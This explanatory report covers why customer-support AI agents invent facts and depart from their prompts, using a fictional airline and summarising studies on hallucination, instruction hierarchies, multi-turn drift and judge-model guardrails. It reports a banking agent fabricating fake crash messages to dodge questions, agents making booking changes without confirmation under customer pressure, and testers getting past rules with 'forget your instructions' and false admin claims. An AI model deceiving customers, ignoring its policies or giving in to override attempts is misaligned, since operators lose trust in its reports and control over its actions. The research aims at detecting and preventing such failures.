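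Disagreement between sampled answers is a weaker sign of confabulation once a reply already contains an invention. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examined long answers from small Qwen3 models and found that one unsupported claim made the next more likely to be unsupported too. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the risk was 1.7 times as high as after a supported claim. Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, was also about 30% lower on these follow-on inventions than on the first one.

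In the airline's case, a reply that promises refunds within 90 days might then invent a form for claiming them. Every later word depends on the false promise, so repeated continuations could all include the same form. A check that stops the first false claim is therefore more useful than one that examines only the end of a reply.

In Chakrabarti's tests, bigger models invented less overall, but one invented claim raised the risk of another by more than it did in smaller models. On one of the benchmarks, the share of supported claims rose from 37% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 75% for the largest. Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable therefore overstates the result.

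All these checks require extra computation, which researchers have tried to avoid. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy probes, which are meant to provide a similar warning with less computation, and other small detectors that avoid repeated sampling. The probes read the model's internal activations, so a business can use them with an open-weight model it runs itself but not with a model it rents through an API.

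For rented models, *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a substitute in which a separate open-weight model calculates how improbable the finished answer's tokens are. This measures the second model's uncertainty, which can differ from the first's. If both models learned the same false refund rule from the web, neither model's uncertainty would reveal the error.

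### Why models guess instead of declining

An agent that handed over every question it couldn't answer would rarely confabulate. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why models tend to answer anyway. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Grammar and spelling follow patterns that a model can learn, but a birthday doesn't. The paper makes this precise by comparing writing with a simpler task, which is to say whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are errors, and use the language model to sort them by accepting every statement whose probability is above a certain threshold. Then

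$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test statements it misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures how much the model's probabilities differ from the training text at that threshold, and pretraining tends to make it small.

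For birthdays, $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is small because each person has 364 possible wrong dates. A model that has never seen a birthday can't tell the right date from the wrong ones better than chance, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is near one half and the lower bound on err is near 100%. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues also show that the error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. This is because when many facts appear only once, many others probably never appear.

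A small airline's refund deadline is this kind of fact, because a model can't deduce it from other airlines' rules and it may appear on only one web page.

The bound applies to models straight after pretraining, and later training could teach them to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers grade models discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so guessing scores better than declining whenever $p > 0$. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

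Their 2026 paper, a revision published in *Nature*, shows how misleading this grading can be. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0%, so o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy. But o4-mini answered 76.8% incorrectly and declined almost none, while GPT-5-mini answered only 20.8% incorrectly and declined the rest.

The remedy they propose is to subtract $L$ points for each wrong answer and tell the model so in the question. Answering then pays only if

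$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

In the airline example, the agent's preferred reply had a probability of 51%. If that reflects its chance of being right, grading on accuracy alone favours giving the reply. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, the agent would need to be at least 75% likely to be right, so a handover is the better choice. The four leading models in the *Nature* paper declined more often when their instructions stated a higher penalty. But at penalties of 3 and 9, they still guessed so often that each would have scored better by declining every question. An airline that writes "answer only if you are sure" in its system prompt should expect some improvement but not rely on it.

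*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) extends the argument to four other well-known benchmarks and narrows it. On multiple-choice tests, a random guess scores better on average than declining, even if the model knows nothing about the question. On open questions, where a random answer is almost never right, guessing helps only if the model has some idea of the answer.

Others think benchmark grading is only part of the cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to the training stage in which models learn from human ratings. People often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the model learns to produce what they prefer. This could happen even if every benchmark rewarded "I don't know". OpenAI also writes, in its summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, that evaluations encourage guessing but don't directly cause hallucinations.

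A more pessimistic view is that no training could solve the problem. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database and said "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would be useless as a general chatbot, but it isn't far from what an airline wants from a support agent, so the proof matters less in a closed domain.

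There is also evidence that models have some of the information they would need to decline. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten small open-weight models and compared the highest score for a token that begins an answer with the highest score for one that begins a refusal. The gap was usually smaller on unanswerable questions, so the models' internal calculations reflected that something was missing. But the components that favour answering acted in earlier layers, and those that favour declining acted later, often too weakly to reverse the result.

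Training can shift this balance. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that giving models a moderate reward for saying "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Nguyen and colleagues instead trained a small classifier on the components they had identified, leaving the models unchanged. Its decisions to answer or decline were correct 12.2 percentage points more often than decisions based on the models' own scores, and it made 2.5 times fewer unnecessary refusals.

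### When the documents don't settle the question

A closed-domain agent doesn't have to remember the refund rule if the software puts it in the prompt. In OATML's experiments, some of the test questions came with a passage that contained the answer, but the researchers withheld these passages because models given them made too few mistakes to study. An agent is therefore most likely to invent an answer when the supplied text doesn't contain it.

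The documents may have a gap. If the airline's policy covers only unused and fully used tickets, neither rule applies to a customer who has flown only the outward half of a return trip. The prompt still contains a refund question and a page of refund rules, so the most probable continuation is a refund answer, which the model can produce from other airlines' rules in its training data.

A search failure has the same effect on the model as a gap, even though the airline wrote the rule. The software might retrieve the wrong page, such as one about refunds for cancelled flights, because it shares many words with the question. It might instead retrieve only the first half of the right page and miss an exception in the second half, in which case the agent could give a wrong answer that the supplied text fully supports.

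Contradictions between documents are different because the model has a source for each answer. If an old page promises refunds within 90 days and a newer one allows them only before travel, the model may score the two rules closely, and customers may get different answers from run to run. The 90-day answer is wrong, but a program that only looks for supporting text would pass it because the old page supports it. Deleting that page would help more than lowering the temperature.

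These faults can also produce errors that never vary. If the search always returns the same wrong page, the agent may repeat that page's rule every time, and semantic entropy will be 0. An airline that repeats a question to test its agent should also check which passages the software retrieved.

Nguyen and colleagues tested how models respond when information is missing, using three sets of questions. In the first, the model must combine facts from several documents, and the unanswerable questions lack one of the documents needed. The second pairs questions with passages that are on the right topic but don't contain the answer. The third consists of questions with no definite answer. Across the three sets, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters to 41% for a Gemma model with 4 billion. About 98% of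 the time, a model's leaning matched what it then wrote.

An airline can copy this method by taking questions that its agent answers correctly, removing the relevant rule from the documents, and counting how often the agent still states a rule instead of handing the customer over.

### Error rates in late 2026

The strongest current models are much larger than those Nguyen and colleagues tested, and they make fewer errors. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of difficult factual questions. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. In November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 67 on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a version from which the company has removed questions that had become too easy.

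Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, so a score of 67 implies that it gets about 12% wrong and doesn't fully answer the remaining 9%. When it lacks the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 do so only 4% of the time, the lowest rate in the ranking. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that presumably declines most of the questions, ranks third at 8%. A low rate shows that a model seldom guesses, but is little indication of how many customers it could help.

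These questions test what a model remembers, whereas an airline's agent should answer from documents. A model that recalls facts well might still fill a gap in a policy with a rule from elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues cite large-scale evaluations in which even leading models did not reliably decline to answer when information was missing. Neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably solved the problem in those evaluations.

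Some of Artificial Analysis's other tests are closer to the work agents do. One uses 120 legal tasks and gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, judged against its sources, even if it meets every other requirement. Another, τ³-Banking, requires an agent to find the relevant rules in a large collection of bank documents and use tools to resolve a customer's problem. An agent can also fail these tests by omitting something or calling the wrong tool, so the failure rate on either would overstate how often it invents things.

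## Why agents depart from their prompts in unexpected conversations

The airline's agent is more likely to deviate from its system prompt in conversations that the airline didn't foresee, for instance when a tool fails or a customer won't accept a refusal.

### Why a system prompt doesn't bind the model

The system prompt is only part of the text the model uses to score possible next tokens. A rule against refunds after travel lowers the scores of tokens that lead towards promising such a refund, but a customer's argument can raise them again, and no step in the calculation rules out the forbidden reply.

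Models usually follow the system prompt over the customer because developers train them to. The software labels each part of the text with a role, such as system, user or tool, and models learn in training which role takes priority when instructions conflict. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes this ranking as brittle, since a model can give a user's request more weight than the system prompt. According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), training fixes the role labels, so models learn fewer than five levels of authority, and it is unclear whether they can handle more. An airline can't count on a model to put the legal department's rules above the marketing department's if both are in the same prompt.

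OpenAI's ranking has four levels. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, put the model provider's system message first, then the message from the developer of the application, then the user's messages, and tool results last. Under this scheme, the airline's standing instructions would normally be the developer message. To apply the ranking, go through the roles from highest to lowest while keeping a set $S$ of replies that are still acceptable. At first, $S$ contains every possible reply. If $A$ is the set of replies that the next role's instructions allow, then

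$$S_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} S \cap A & \text{if some reply is in both sets} \\ S & \text{if none is} \end{cases}$$

An agent should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it can do so without breaking a higher-ranked one. For example, if an airline forbids refunds after travel, the agent should refuse a customer who demands one, but it should give the refusal in Spanish if the customer asks for that, because answering in Spanish doesn't break the refund rule.

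Models only approximate this policy. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret, while a second model searched for messages that would make it fail. GPT-5-Mini's score rose from 83% to 95% on a test of conflicts between developer and user instructions, and from 64% to 88% against human testers who adapted their attacks to the model. Even after this training, a determined person could still get past the higher-ranked instruction fairly often.

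Because tool results rank low, an airline's refund rule may carry less authority than the customer's request if the agent retrieves the rule through a search tool. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tested 12 models in simulated workplaces and found that they broke rules stated by the user 4.7% of the time on average, but rules contained in documents 32.2% of the time. When the agents were more persistent, the averages rose to 8.5% and 43.6%. The ranking may not have caused the gap. Without the added persistence, six of the models broke document rules in 50% to 66% of cases and the other six in 0.5% to 6.2%. An airline that keeps its rules in a searchable handbook should test whether its own model obeys them there.

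Precise rules seem to work better than vague ones. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examined, in two studies, how closely a deployed agent that helped people reflect followed its instructions. The agent averaged 3.8 sentences per turn when its prompt told it to avoid long responses, and 2.3 when a later prompt set a limit of two sentences. Changing the instructions about challenging participants had no effect. The participants also changed between the studies, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference in length.

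*EVA-Bench* (2026) flagged at least one policy violation in 61% of conversations with voice agents. This figure may understate the problem, because an agent that hangs early has less time to break a rule. One system's rate rose from 48% to 63% when the benchmark counted only completed conversations.

### Questions outside the agent's scope

Suppose a customer asks the airline's agent whether a business flight is tax-deductible. The system prompt covers bookings and refunds but not tax. The model has learned a lot about tax from its training text, and its later training rewarded helpful answers, so a tax answer may well be the most probable continuation.

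The airline could add "discuss only our flights", but the model would still have to judge what that includes. A question about whether a passenger needs a visa for a layover might or might not count. A ban on a specific, recognizable behaviour is easier to follow. The reflection agent was supposed to leave the reflecting to the participants, and *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* found only two turns in all the agent's conversations where it gave long, unprompted advice.

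An agent's strange off-topic remarks sometimes come from a human-written script rather than a language model. In February 2026, customers of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths complained that its phone assistant, Olive, claimed to be a real person and talked about its mother. AI Incident Database's *Woolworths Olive* lists these anecdotes as "reportedly generated" by the chatbot after an upgrade to Google's Gemini. But RNZ's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026) reports that, according to Woolworths, a team member wrote Olive's remarks about birthdays several years earlier. One customer's complaint fits this explanation, because Olive mentioned its mother's year of birth just after the customer gave a date of birth.

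The company's statement covers only the birthday remarks, so the origin of the others is less certain. Olive's programmers had scripted the birthday remarks, so these were neither confabulations nor prompt deviations. Woolworths fixed the problem by deleting the script.

### Missing data and failed tools

An airline's agent should say that it can't see a booking if the lookup fails, and ask for the booking number if the customer hasn't given one. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stop in such cases. It used 703 simulated support conversations about online shopping, loans and telecommunications, each with a procedure that fixed which tools the agent should call and in what order. In some conversations the customer lacked required information, and in others a tool failed, so the agent had to skip the calls that were no longer possible.

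An agent scored zero for a conversation if it left out, added or reordered a tool call. Otherwise, its score was the share of values it had entered correctly. With the whole procedure in one system prompt, GPT-4o scored 0.87 when everything worked, 0.51 when a tool failed and 0.31 when information was missing. Agents set up this way often continued to the next step despite these problems, and sometimes entered the wrong values. In one case, a customer gave a credit score of 720, but the agent entered 700, the example in the tool's description.

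GPT-4o did much better when the software gave it the instructions and tools for only one step at a time. It then scored 0.86 when a tool failed and 0.53 when information was missing. Many of the failures therefore came from how the agent was built. The four models in the study date from 2024, and current ones may do better. GPT-4o also played the customers and sometimes supplied details that weren't in the script, which may have lowered some scores unfairly.

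### Rules that can't all be obeyed

A failed tool is harder to handle if the prompt also forbids the honest replies. The airline might tell its agent to resolve every refund query, never mention technical problems and never send customers elsewhere. If the reservation database then goes down, no truthful reply satisfies all three rules.

OpenAI's ranking doesn't help here, because it settles conflicts between roles and these rules all come from the same role. No reply can satisfy contradictory rules, so the formula, taken literally, would even discard all of the airline's instructions.

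*Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026), a study by three J.P. Morgan researchers, examined what a model does in this position. The study began with an incident in a test of a GPT-4o banking agent that could give billing information only after the customer entered a one-time password. A tester told the agent to forget its instructions and then posed as an administrator, but it kept asking for the password. The tester then wrote that the connection would "die" unless the agent gave the information. The agent answered with Python error messages three times in a row, and went back to normal when the tester offered the password.

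Rodríguez and colleagues report that the model made up these error messages. They call this "thanatosis", the biological term for playing dead. The memory addresses in the messages contain the letter "w", which can't appear in a real hexadecimal address. This supports the researchers' account, unless someone edited the transcript. Without that evidence, a real fault would be a reasonable suspicion, because the messages resemble those of a common Python library for retrying failed requests. The fake crash did not recur in their controlled experiments.

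For those experiments, they gave GPT-4o the role of a bank employee and used a finite-state machine, a program that permits only listed steps, to block the customer's main request. A second model played an increasingly frustrated customer. The researchers then removed the agent's honest ways out in stages, each adding to the one before:

| Level | What the researchers added | Way out removed |
|---|---|---|
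| 0 | Nothing beyond the blocked request | None |
| 1 | A threat to decommission the agent | None |
| 2 | Permission to give plausible explanations | None |
| 3 | Hints towards invented explanations | None |
| 4 | A display that warned of rule violations | Revealing data |
| 5 | Removal of all billing data, and detection of any break in character | Dropping the role |
| 6 | A statement that the agent didn't know the bank's policies | Citing policy |
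| 7 | A ban on retractions, and examples of excuses | Taking back a claim |
| 8 | A customer who presented contrary evidence | None |

At levels 0 to 3, the agent made no fabrications in 360 turns, but it departed from its prompt by revealing data 62 times and dropping its role 26 times, for instance by admitting to being an AI. Rodríguez and colleagues count these responses as honest alternatives to fabrication, but a bank might prefer an invented excuse to a data leak.

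The paper reports level 4 inconsistently. Its table lists no fabrications in 60 turns, but its text describes the agent citing "audit restrictions" that weren't in the prompt. At level 5 the fabrications are clear. In one session, the prompt described only a customer record that was still loading. By turn 12 the agent was blaming an audit restriction, and by turn 19 it was blaming a slow hand-off between the customer records and a billing module. At level 7 the prompt included fragments of error messages, and the agent expanded them into specific faults.

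The researchers also ran eight sessions of 60 turns at temperature 0. The table gives the number of turns with fabrications and, in brackets, the turn of the first one:

| Simulated customer | Level 5 | Level 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the agent to its promises, run 1 | 8 (turn 32) | 30 (turn 17) |
| Holds the agent to its promises, run 2 | 1 (turn 27) | 23 (turn 11) |
| Asks technical questions, run 1 | 5 (turn 25) | 18 (turn 16) |
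| Asks technical questions, run 2 | 0 | 0 |

The agent fabricated in six of the eight sessions, starting between turns 11 and 32. The paper's summary contains two errors. It reports 3.8 times as many fabrications at level 7 as at level 5, but the totals are 71 and 14, a ratio of about five. It also lists four sessions with at least five fabricated turns, but there were five such sessions.

The agent fabricated in all five divisions of the simulated bank at level 7 and in four of the five at level 5. The exception was a compliance officer, whose formal style allowed it to say truthfully that it was not authorized to comment, so it didn't need to invent an excuse.

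At level 8, the customer challenged the agent with evidence such as a status page showing no faults. The agent then dropped its technical claims and settled on a single vaguer story, which was also unfounded.

In six further trials, the researchers inserted the customer's real balance and next payment partway through a conversation. At level 5, the agent used the figures when they arrived at turn 5, before it had fabricated anything. At turn 10, after one fabrication, it acknowledged them but still blamed the system. At turns 15 and 20, it ignored them. It also ignored them in both trials at level 7, and went on to fabricate in 12 more turns in one trial and 14 in the other.

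Rodríguez and colleagues call this a "point of no return", but warn that each trial was a single run. The level 7 trials are weak evidence because the prompt had forbidden the agent to retract earlier claims, so it was arguably following instructions when it ignored the figures. The level 5 trials don't have that problem, and they fit Chakrabarti's finding that one unsupported claim makes the next more likely. However, a later insertion also meant a longer conversation, and length alone could have had some effect.

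The researchers argue that ordinary guardrails create the same conflicts without anyone intending it. A business may restrict the data its agent can see, tell it to stay in its role and forbid it to redirect customers. Each measure is sensible alone, but together they can leave the agent with no honest reply when a database fails. Agent software also often copies raw error messages into the model's context, which gives the model material for a technical excuse. Some guardrails reject a reply and request another with an explanation of what was wrong, which could encourage the model to write whatever will pass. The researchers present their claims about particular types of guardrail as hypotheses and test none of them.

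The fabrication rates may not generalize, because the study used one model from 2024 and only a few sessions, most of them longer than a typical support conversation. The paper calls the fabrications "spontaneous", which is too strong because by level 5 the prompt had already permitted plausible explanations and hinted at invented ones. Permission alone wasn't enough to cause them, however, since the agent didn't fabricate at levels 2 and 3. It started once the alternatives to fabricating were gone. An airline can keep an alternative available by allowing its agent to say that it can't see the booking and to hand the customer to a colleague.

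### Long conversations

Customers rarely give all the facts at once. Someone might ask about a refund, then mention that the ticket was a return, and then that a travel agency booked it. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split each of 600 complete instructions, for tasks such as writing code or querying a database, into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models, average performance was 39% lower than when the model got the whole instruction in one message.

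The models kept 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces in a single message, so the splitting itself didn't cause the loss.

Performance suffered mainly because the models became less reliable. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and compared the 90th-percentile score with the 10th. The higher score fell by 16% on average, while the gap more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models tended to guess missing details, offer a full solution too early, and keep relying on it after the user supplied new facts. An airline agent might assume a ticket is one-way, calculate a refund, and keep using that amount after learning about the return flight.

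Setting GPT-4o's temperature to 0 cut the gap from 17.8 points to 2.8 when the instruction came in one message. When the instruction came in pieces, the gap was still about 30 points, even with the simulated user also at temperature 0. Repeating all of the user's previous messages at each turn raised GPT-4o's average score from 59 to 65, far below the 93 it scored with a single message.

Not every long conversation has this problem. Performance didn't drop on a translation task in which each turn added new sentences, because the model could translate them separately. An agent may therefore be at greater risk when it assembles a single refund request from five messages than when it answers five unrelated questions in a row.

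These experiments measured whether models succeeded at tasks, not whether they obeyed instructions. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models followed instructions that simulated users gave during long conversations. The models followed the instructions less well as the conversations went on, and their accuracy fell by more than 40% when they had to follow several at once.

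Newer models still perform worse in longer conversations. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) found a drop in all five models it tested, and the models that did best with a single message didn't always lose the least. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on first questions and 59.0 on follow-up questions. Follow-up questions may be harder, so conversation length might not explain the whole drop.

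Document search doesn't solve the problem and can add to it. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that the drop persisted with every search method tested. Splitting a question across several messages also changed which documents the search returned. If a customer's latest message is "and what if an agency booked it?", a search using only those words may miss the refund policy.

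Researchers disagree about why models do worse in multi-turn conversations. Laban and colleagues blame the models' unreliability. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the models remain capable but misread what users want. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), Chen, Wu and Leskovec trained small models to give the same answers in a conversation as they already gave when the whole request came in one message. This restored 92% to 100% of the single-message performance, which offers some support for the view that the models remain capable.

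### Persistent customers

The airline policy in τ-bench requires the agent to describe any change to a booking and get an explicit "yes" before making it. The benchmark's simulated customers readily agree. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) changed them to reply "just do it and stop asking" the first time the agent asked for confirmation. They would say yes if asked again, so the agent only had to repeat the question to follow the policy.

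GPT-4.1 made changes without the customer's confirmation in 13 of 50 tasks, and the much newer Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 29 of 128 runs. Haiku had always waited for confirmation when customers were cooperative. In one GPT-4.1 conversation, a customer wanted to downgrade a family's flights, and the agent responded to an impatient message from the customer by creating a new booking that nobody had requested.

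The unconfirmed change was often what the customer wanted, which makes the violation hard to notice. In the first set of Haiku runs, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still got full marks, because τ-bench scores were based mainly on the final state of the database. An airline that checks only whether bookings end up correct would also miss these cases, at least until a customer disputes having agreed to a change.

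Milder pressure is less of a problem. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that when a user only asked an agent to double-check, answers that had followed the rules still followed them 80% to 100% of the time, and answers that had broken them often improved. With the GLM models, however, compliant answers tended to get worse and violations persisted.

An agent may also give in more easily when it is declining to answer than when it is defending an answer. In tests with medical dialogues, *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) found that larger models could hold on to a correct answer under repeated pressure but had more trouble continuing to decline when the user kept suggesting wrong answers. An airline agent might therefore defend a refund rule it can quote, but give in to a customer's claim about a half-used ticket that the rules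 don't cover.

### How a small difference changes an agent's actions

The J.P. Morgan sessions differed from one another even though the agent ran at temperature 0. Rodríguez and colleagues infer from that setting that fabrication was the model's most likely continuation rather than an accident of sampling. Yet with the technical customer at level 7, one session had 18 fabricated turns and the other had none.

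Both can be true, because the most probable continuation depends on the text so far, which probably differed between the two sessions. A language model played the customer, with a different random seed in each session. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), an exact repeat requires the same model, context, decoding settings, random state and numerical environment. The numerical environment may also have differed, since OpenAI's servers can give different results at temperature 0, as a footnote in the J.P. Morgan paper acknowledges. That paper's data can't separate this non-determinism from sensitivity to the customer's wording.

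Tools can make small differences larger. A different word may lead to a different tool call, which returns different information for the next step. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, traced this in 60,000 runs of coding agents. In one example, two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one run planned to "search" for a piece of code and the other to "check" the source code. The first run then searched a single file, put its correction in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory and succeeded.

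Lowering the temperature only delayed the point at which runs diverged. For the coding model DeepSWE-preview, the median first difference came at token 5 at temperature 1 and at token 56 at temperature 0. The success rate varied about as much from run to run at both temperatures, but its average fell from 31% to 20% at temperature 0. Another model, Devstral 2, did about equally well at both of its settings. A business that lowers the temperature for consistency should check that its agent still performs as well.

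Many differences between runs are harmless. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, at temperature 1, with tools that always gave the same result for the same call. To compare two runs, Yagubyan listed the tools each had used and calculated

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{length of the longer list}}$$

The edit distance is the number of tools one would have to add, remove or replace to turn one list into the other. Suppose one run of the airline agent looks up the reservation, checks the refund policy and issues a refund, while another skips the policy check. The edit distance is 1 and the longer list has three tools, so the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

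The lists of tools had an average similarity of 0.87, and 60% of the first differences occurred in the first two steps. Agents completed 90.2% of runs correctly where the lists were most alike, compared with 61.2% where the lists were less alike. Ambiguous tasks had less similar lists, so ambiguity may explain part of this link. Differences in tool inputs, such as the wording of a search, were not significantly related to success. That wouldn't hold for every input, because a wrong refund amount is a failure even if the agent uses the right tools in the right order.

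Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, propose treating the results of two runs as equivalent if they match in every property that later steps use. For a refund, those properties might be the booking number, the amount and the customer's confirmation. One run could read the policy first and another the reservation, and both would be acceptable if they ended in the same correct refusal.

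Runs that follow the same path can also end differently. *Divergent Paths* (2026) took medical agents' histories up to the point of diagnosis and regenerated each diagnosis several times. For 17% to 34% of the histories, depending on the model, the diagnoses included substantial shares of both right and wrong answers. The study selected cases with mixed outcomes, so the rate would presumably be lower on ordinary cases. Similarly, two runs of the airline's agent could read the same reservation and refund rule, and one could refuse the refund while the other granted it.

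## Guardrails that use a model to judge

A business can't make its agent obey every instruction, but it can check what the agent receives, writes and does. One way is to use a second model as a judge. The judge reads a message, a draft reply or a proposed action and returns a verdict, which ordinary software uses to allow or block the text or action.

Suppose a customer writes to the fictional airline, "I flew to Denver on Tuesday. Can I get my money back, and is the ticket tax-deductible?" The airline gives refunds only before travel, and its agent isn't supposed to discuss tax. Four checks could apply: an input filter and a topic check on the message, a grounding check on the draft reply, and a judge that reviews any refund the agent tries to make.

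### The input filter

An input filter looks for harmful messages before they reach the agent's model. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early one from Meta, a 7-billion-parameter language model trained to classify conversations. The model reads a list of forbidden categories, an instruction to assess either the user or the agent, and the conversation. Its first output token is "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the categories involved.

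The probability of the "unsafe" token serves as a score. If it is 0.3, a filter with a threshold of 0.5 lets the message through and one with a threshold of 0.2 blocks it. When a filter blocks a message, the software usually sends a fixed refusal.

The Denver message should pass, because Llama Guard's original categories cover harms such as violence, weapons and self-harm. A business can replace these categories with its own, with a few examples of each, without retraining the model.

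The current version, Llama Guard 4, dates from April 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Llama Guard 4 12B* (2025). In Meta's tests, as described in its model description reproduced in project-free-llama's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the model flagged 69% of unsafe English replies and 11% of safe ones. In seven other languages, it flagged 43% of unsafe replies and 3% of safe ones, so the airline's Spanish-speaking customers might get weaker protection. Meta also found that filtering users' messages prevented more violations than filtering replies but caused more refusals. An agent can sometimes answer a bad request safely if the filter doesn't block the request first.

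Meta also offers LlamaFirewall, a guardrail system for agents. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues report that Meta uses it in production and that developers can add their own checks by writing a prompt or a text pattern.

General filters often miss violations of more specific rules. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested several of them on requests and conversations related to the EU's AI Act. It used the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a filter catches most violations and raises few false alarms. Llama Guard 2 averaged 0.478, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails 0.283 and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety 0.002. These scores don't measure how well the products detect violent or hateful text, which is closer to their usual purpose. But an airline's refund policy is at least as far from that purpose as the AI Act is, so the filters may also miss violations of it.

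### The topic check

Models are bad at staying within a scope that only the system prompt defines. *OffTopicEval* (2025) found that even the strongest models it tested were far from reliable at declining out-of-scope questions. Short reminders in the prompt helped substantially. A business can also add a separate topic check.

NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA, was an early way to do this. Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023), in *NeMo Guardrails*, describe software that sits between the customer and the agent's model and works in three steps:

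1. A language model condenses the customer's message into a short standard description, such as "ask about tax". The software helps by showing it the most similar examples that the developer has written.
2. The software looks for a conversation rule that matches the description. If the airline has written one for tax questions, it sets the next step, such as "say that the agent can't answer". If no rule matches, the language model chooses the next step.
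3. The language model writes a reply that carries out that step.

The rules are fixed, but a model decides which one applies. If it condenses the Denver message to "ask about refund", the tax rule is never applied. If it chooses "ask about tax", the customer may get a refusal and no answer about the refund.

Newer topic checks can take the rule as plain text. NVIDIA's *Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B* describes a small model that reads the customer's message, the agent's reply and a written policy such as "Do not give financial advice". The model labels the message and the reply separately as harmful or unharmful. NVIDIA warns that performance may drop on very specific policies and advises against relying on the model alone to make decisions.

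NVIDIA has since merged this ability into a newer guard, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026). The guard can write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, but that doesn't always help. On one benchmark of custom policies, reasoning raised the score for a game developer's policy from 0.72 to 0.83 and lowered it for a film producer's policy from 0.86 to 0.73.

Topic checks are harder to get right on real traffic. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *Fence*, tested several at JPMorgan Chase on 200 real queries to a chatbot for a cash management product. Human annotators had marked 154 as on-topic and 46 as off-topic. The counts below follow from the published accuracy and F1 scores, and could be off by two or so:

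| Topic check | Accuracy | Off-topic queries caught (of 46) | On-topic queries blocked (of 154) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, trained for this chatbot | 76% | 22 | 24 |
| Nomic-v1.5, trained for this chatbot | 73% | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.2 with a prompt | 72% | 2 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-1B, untrained | 77% | 0 | 0 |

The untrained model had the highest accuracy, 77%, apparently because it let every query through and 77% of them were on-topic. The best model that did filter queries, which the researchers had trained with their own method, caught about half of the off-topic ones, and about half of the queries it flagged were on-topic. GPT-5.2 caught almost none, but another language model had written its prompt, and a better prompt might have helped.

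The same training method worked much better for detecting attempts to manipulate the chatbot's counterpart, a search engine for financial reports. It reached 95% accuracy, compared with 80% for letting everything through. Manipulation attempts probably look less like normal queries than off-topic questions do.

### The grounding check

Suppose the Denver message passes both checks and the agent drafts the reply "You can request a refund within 90 days after travel". A grounding check compares this draft with the airline's documents before the customer sees it.

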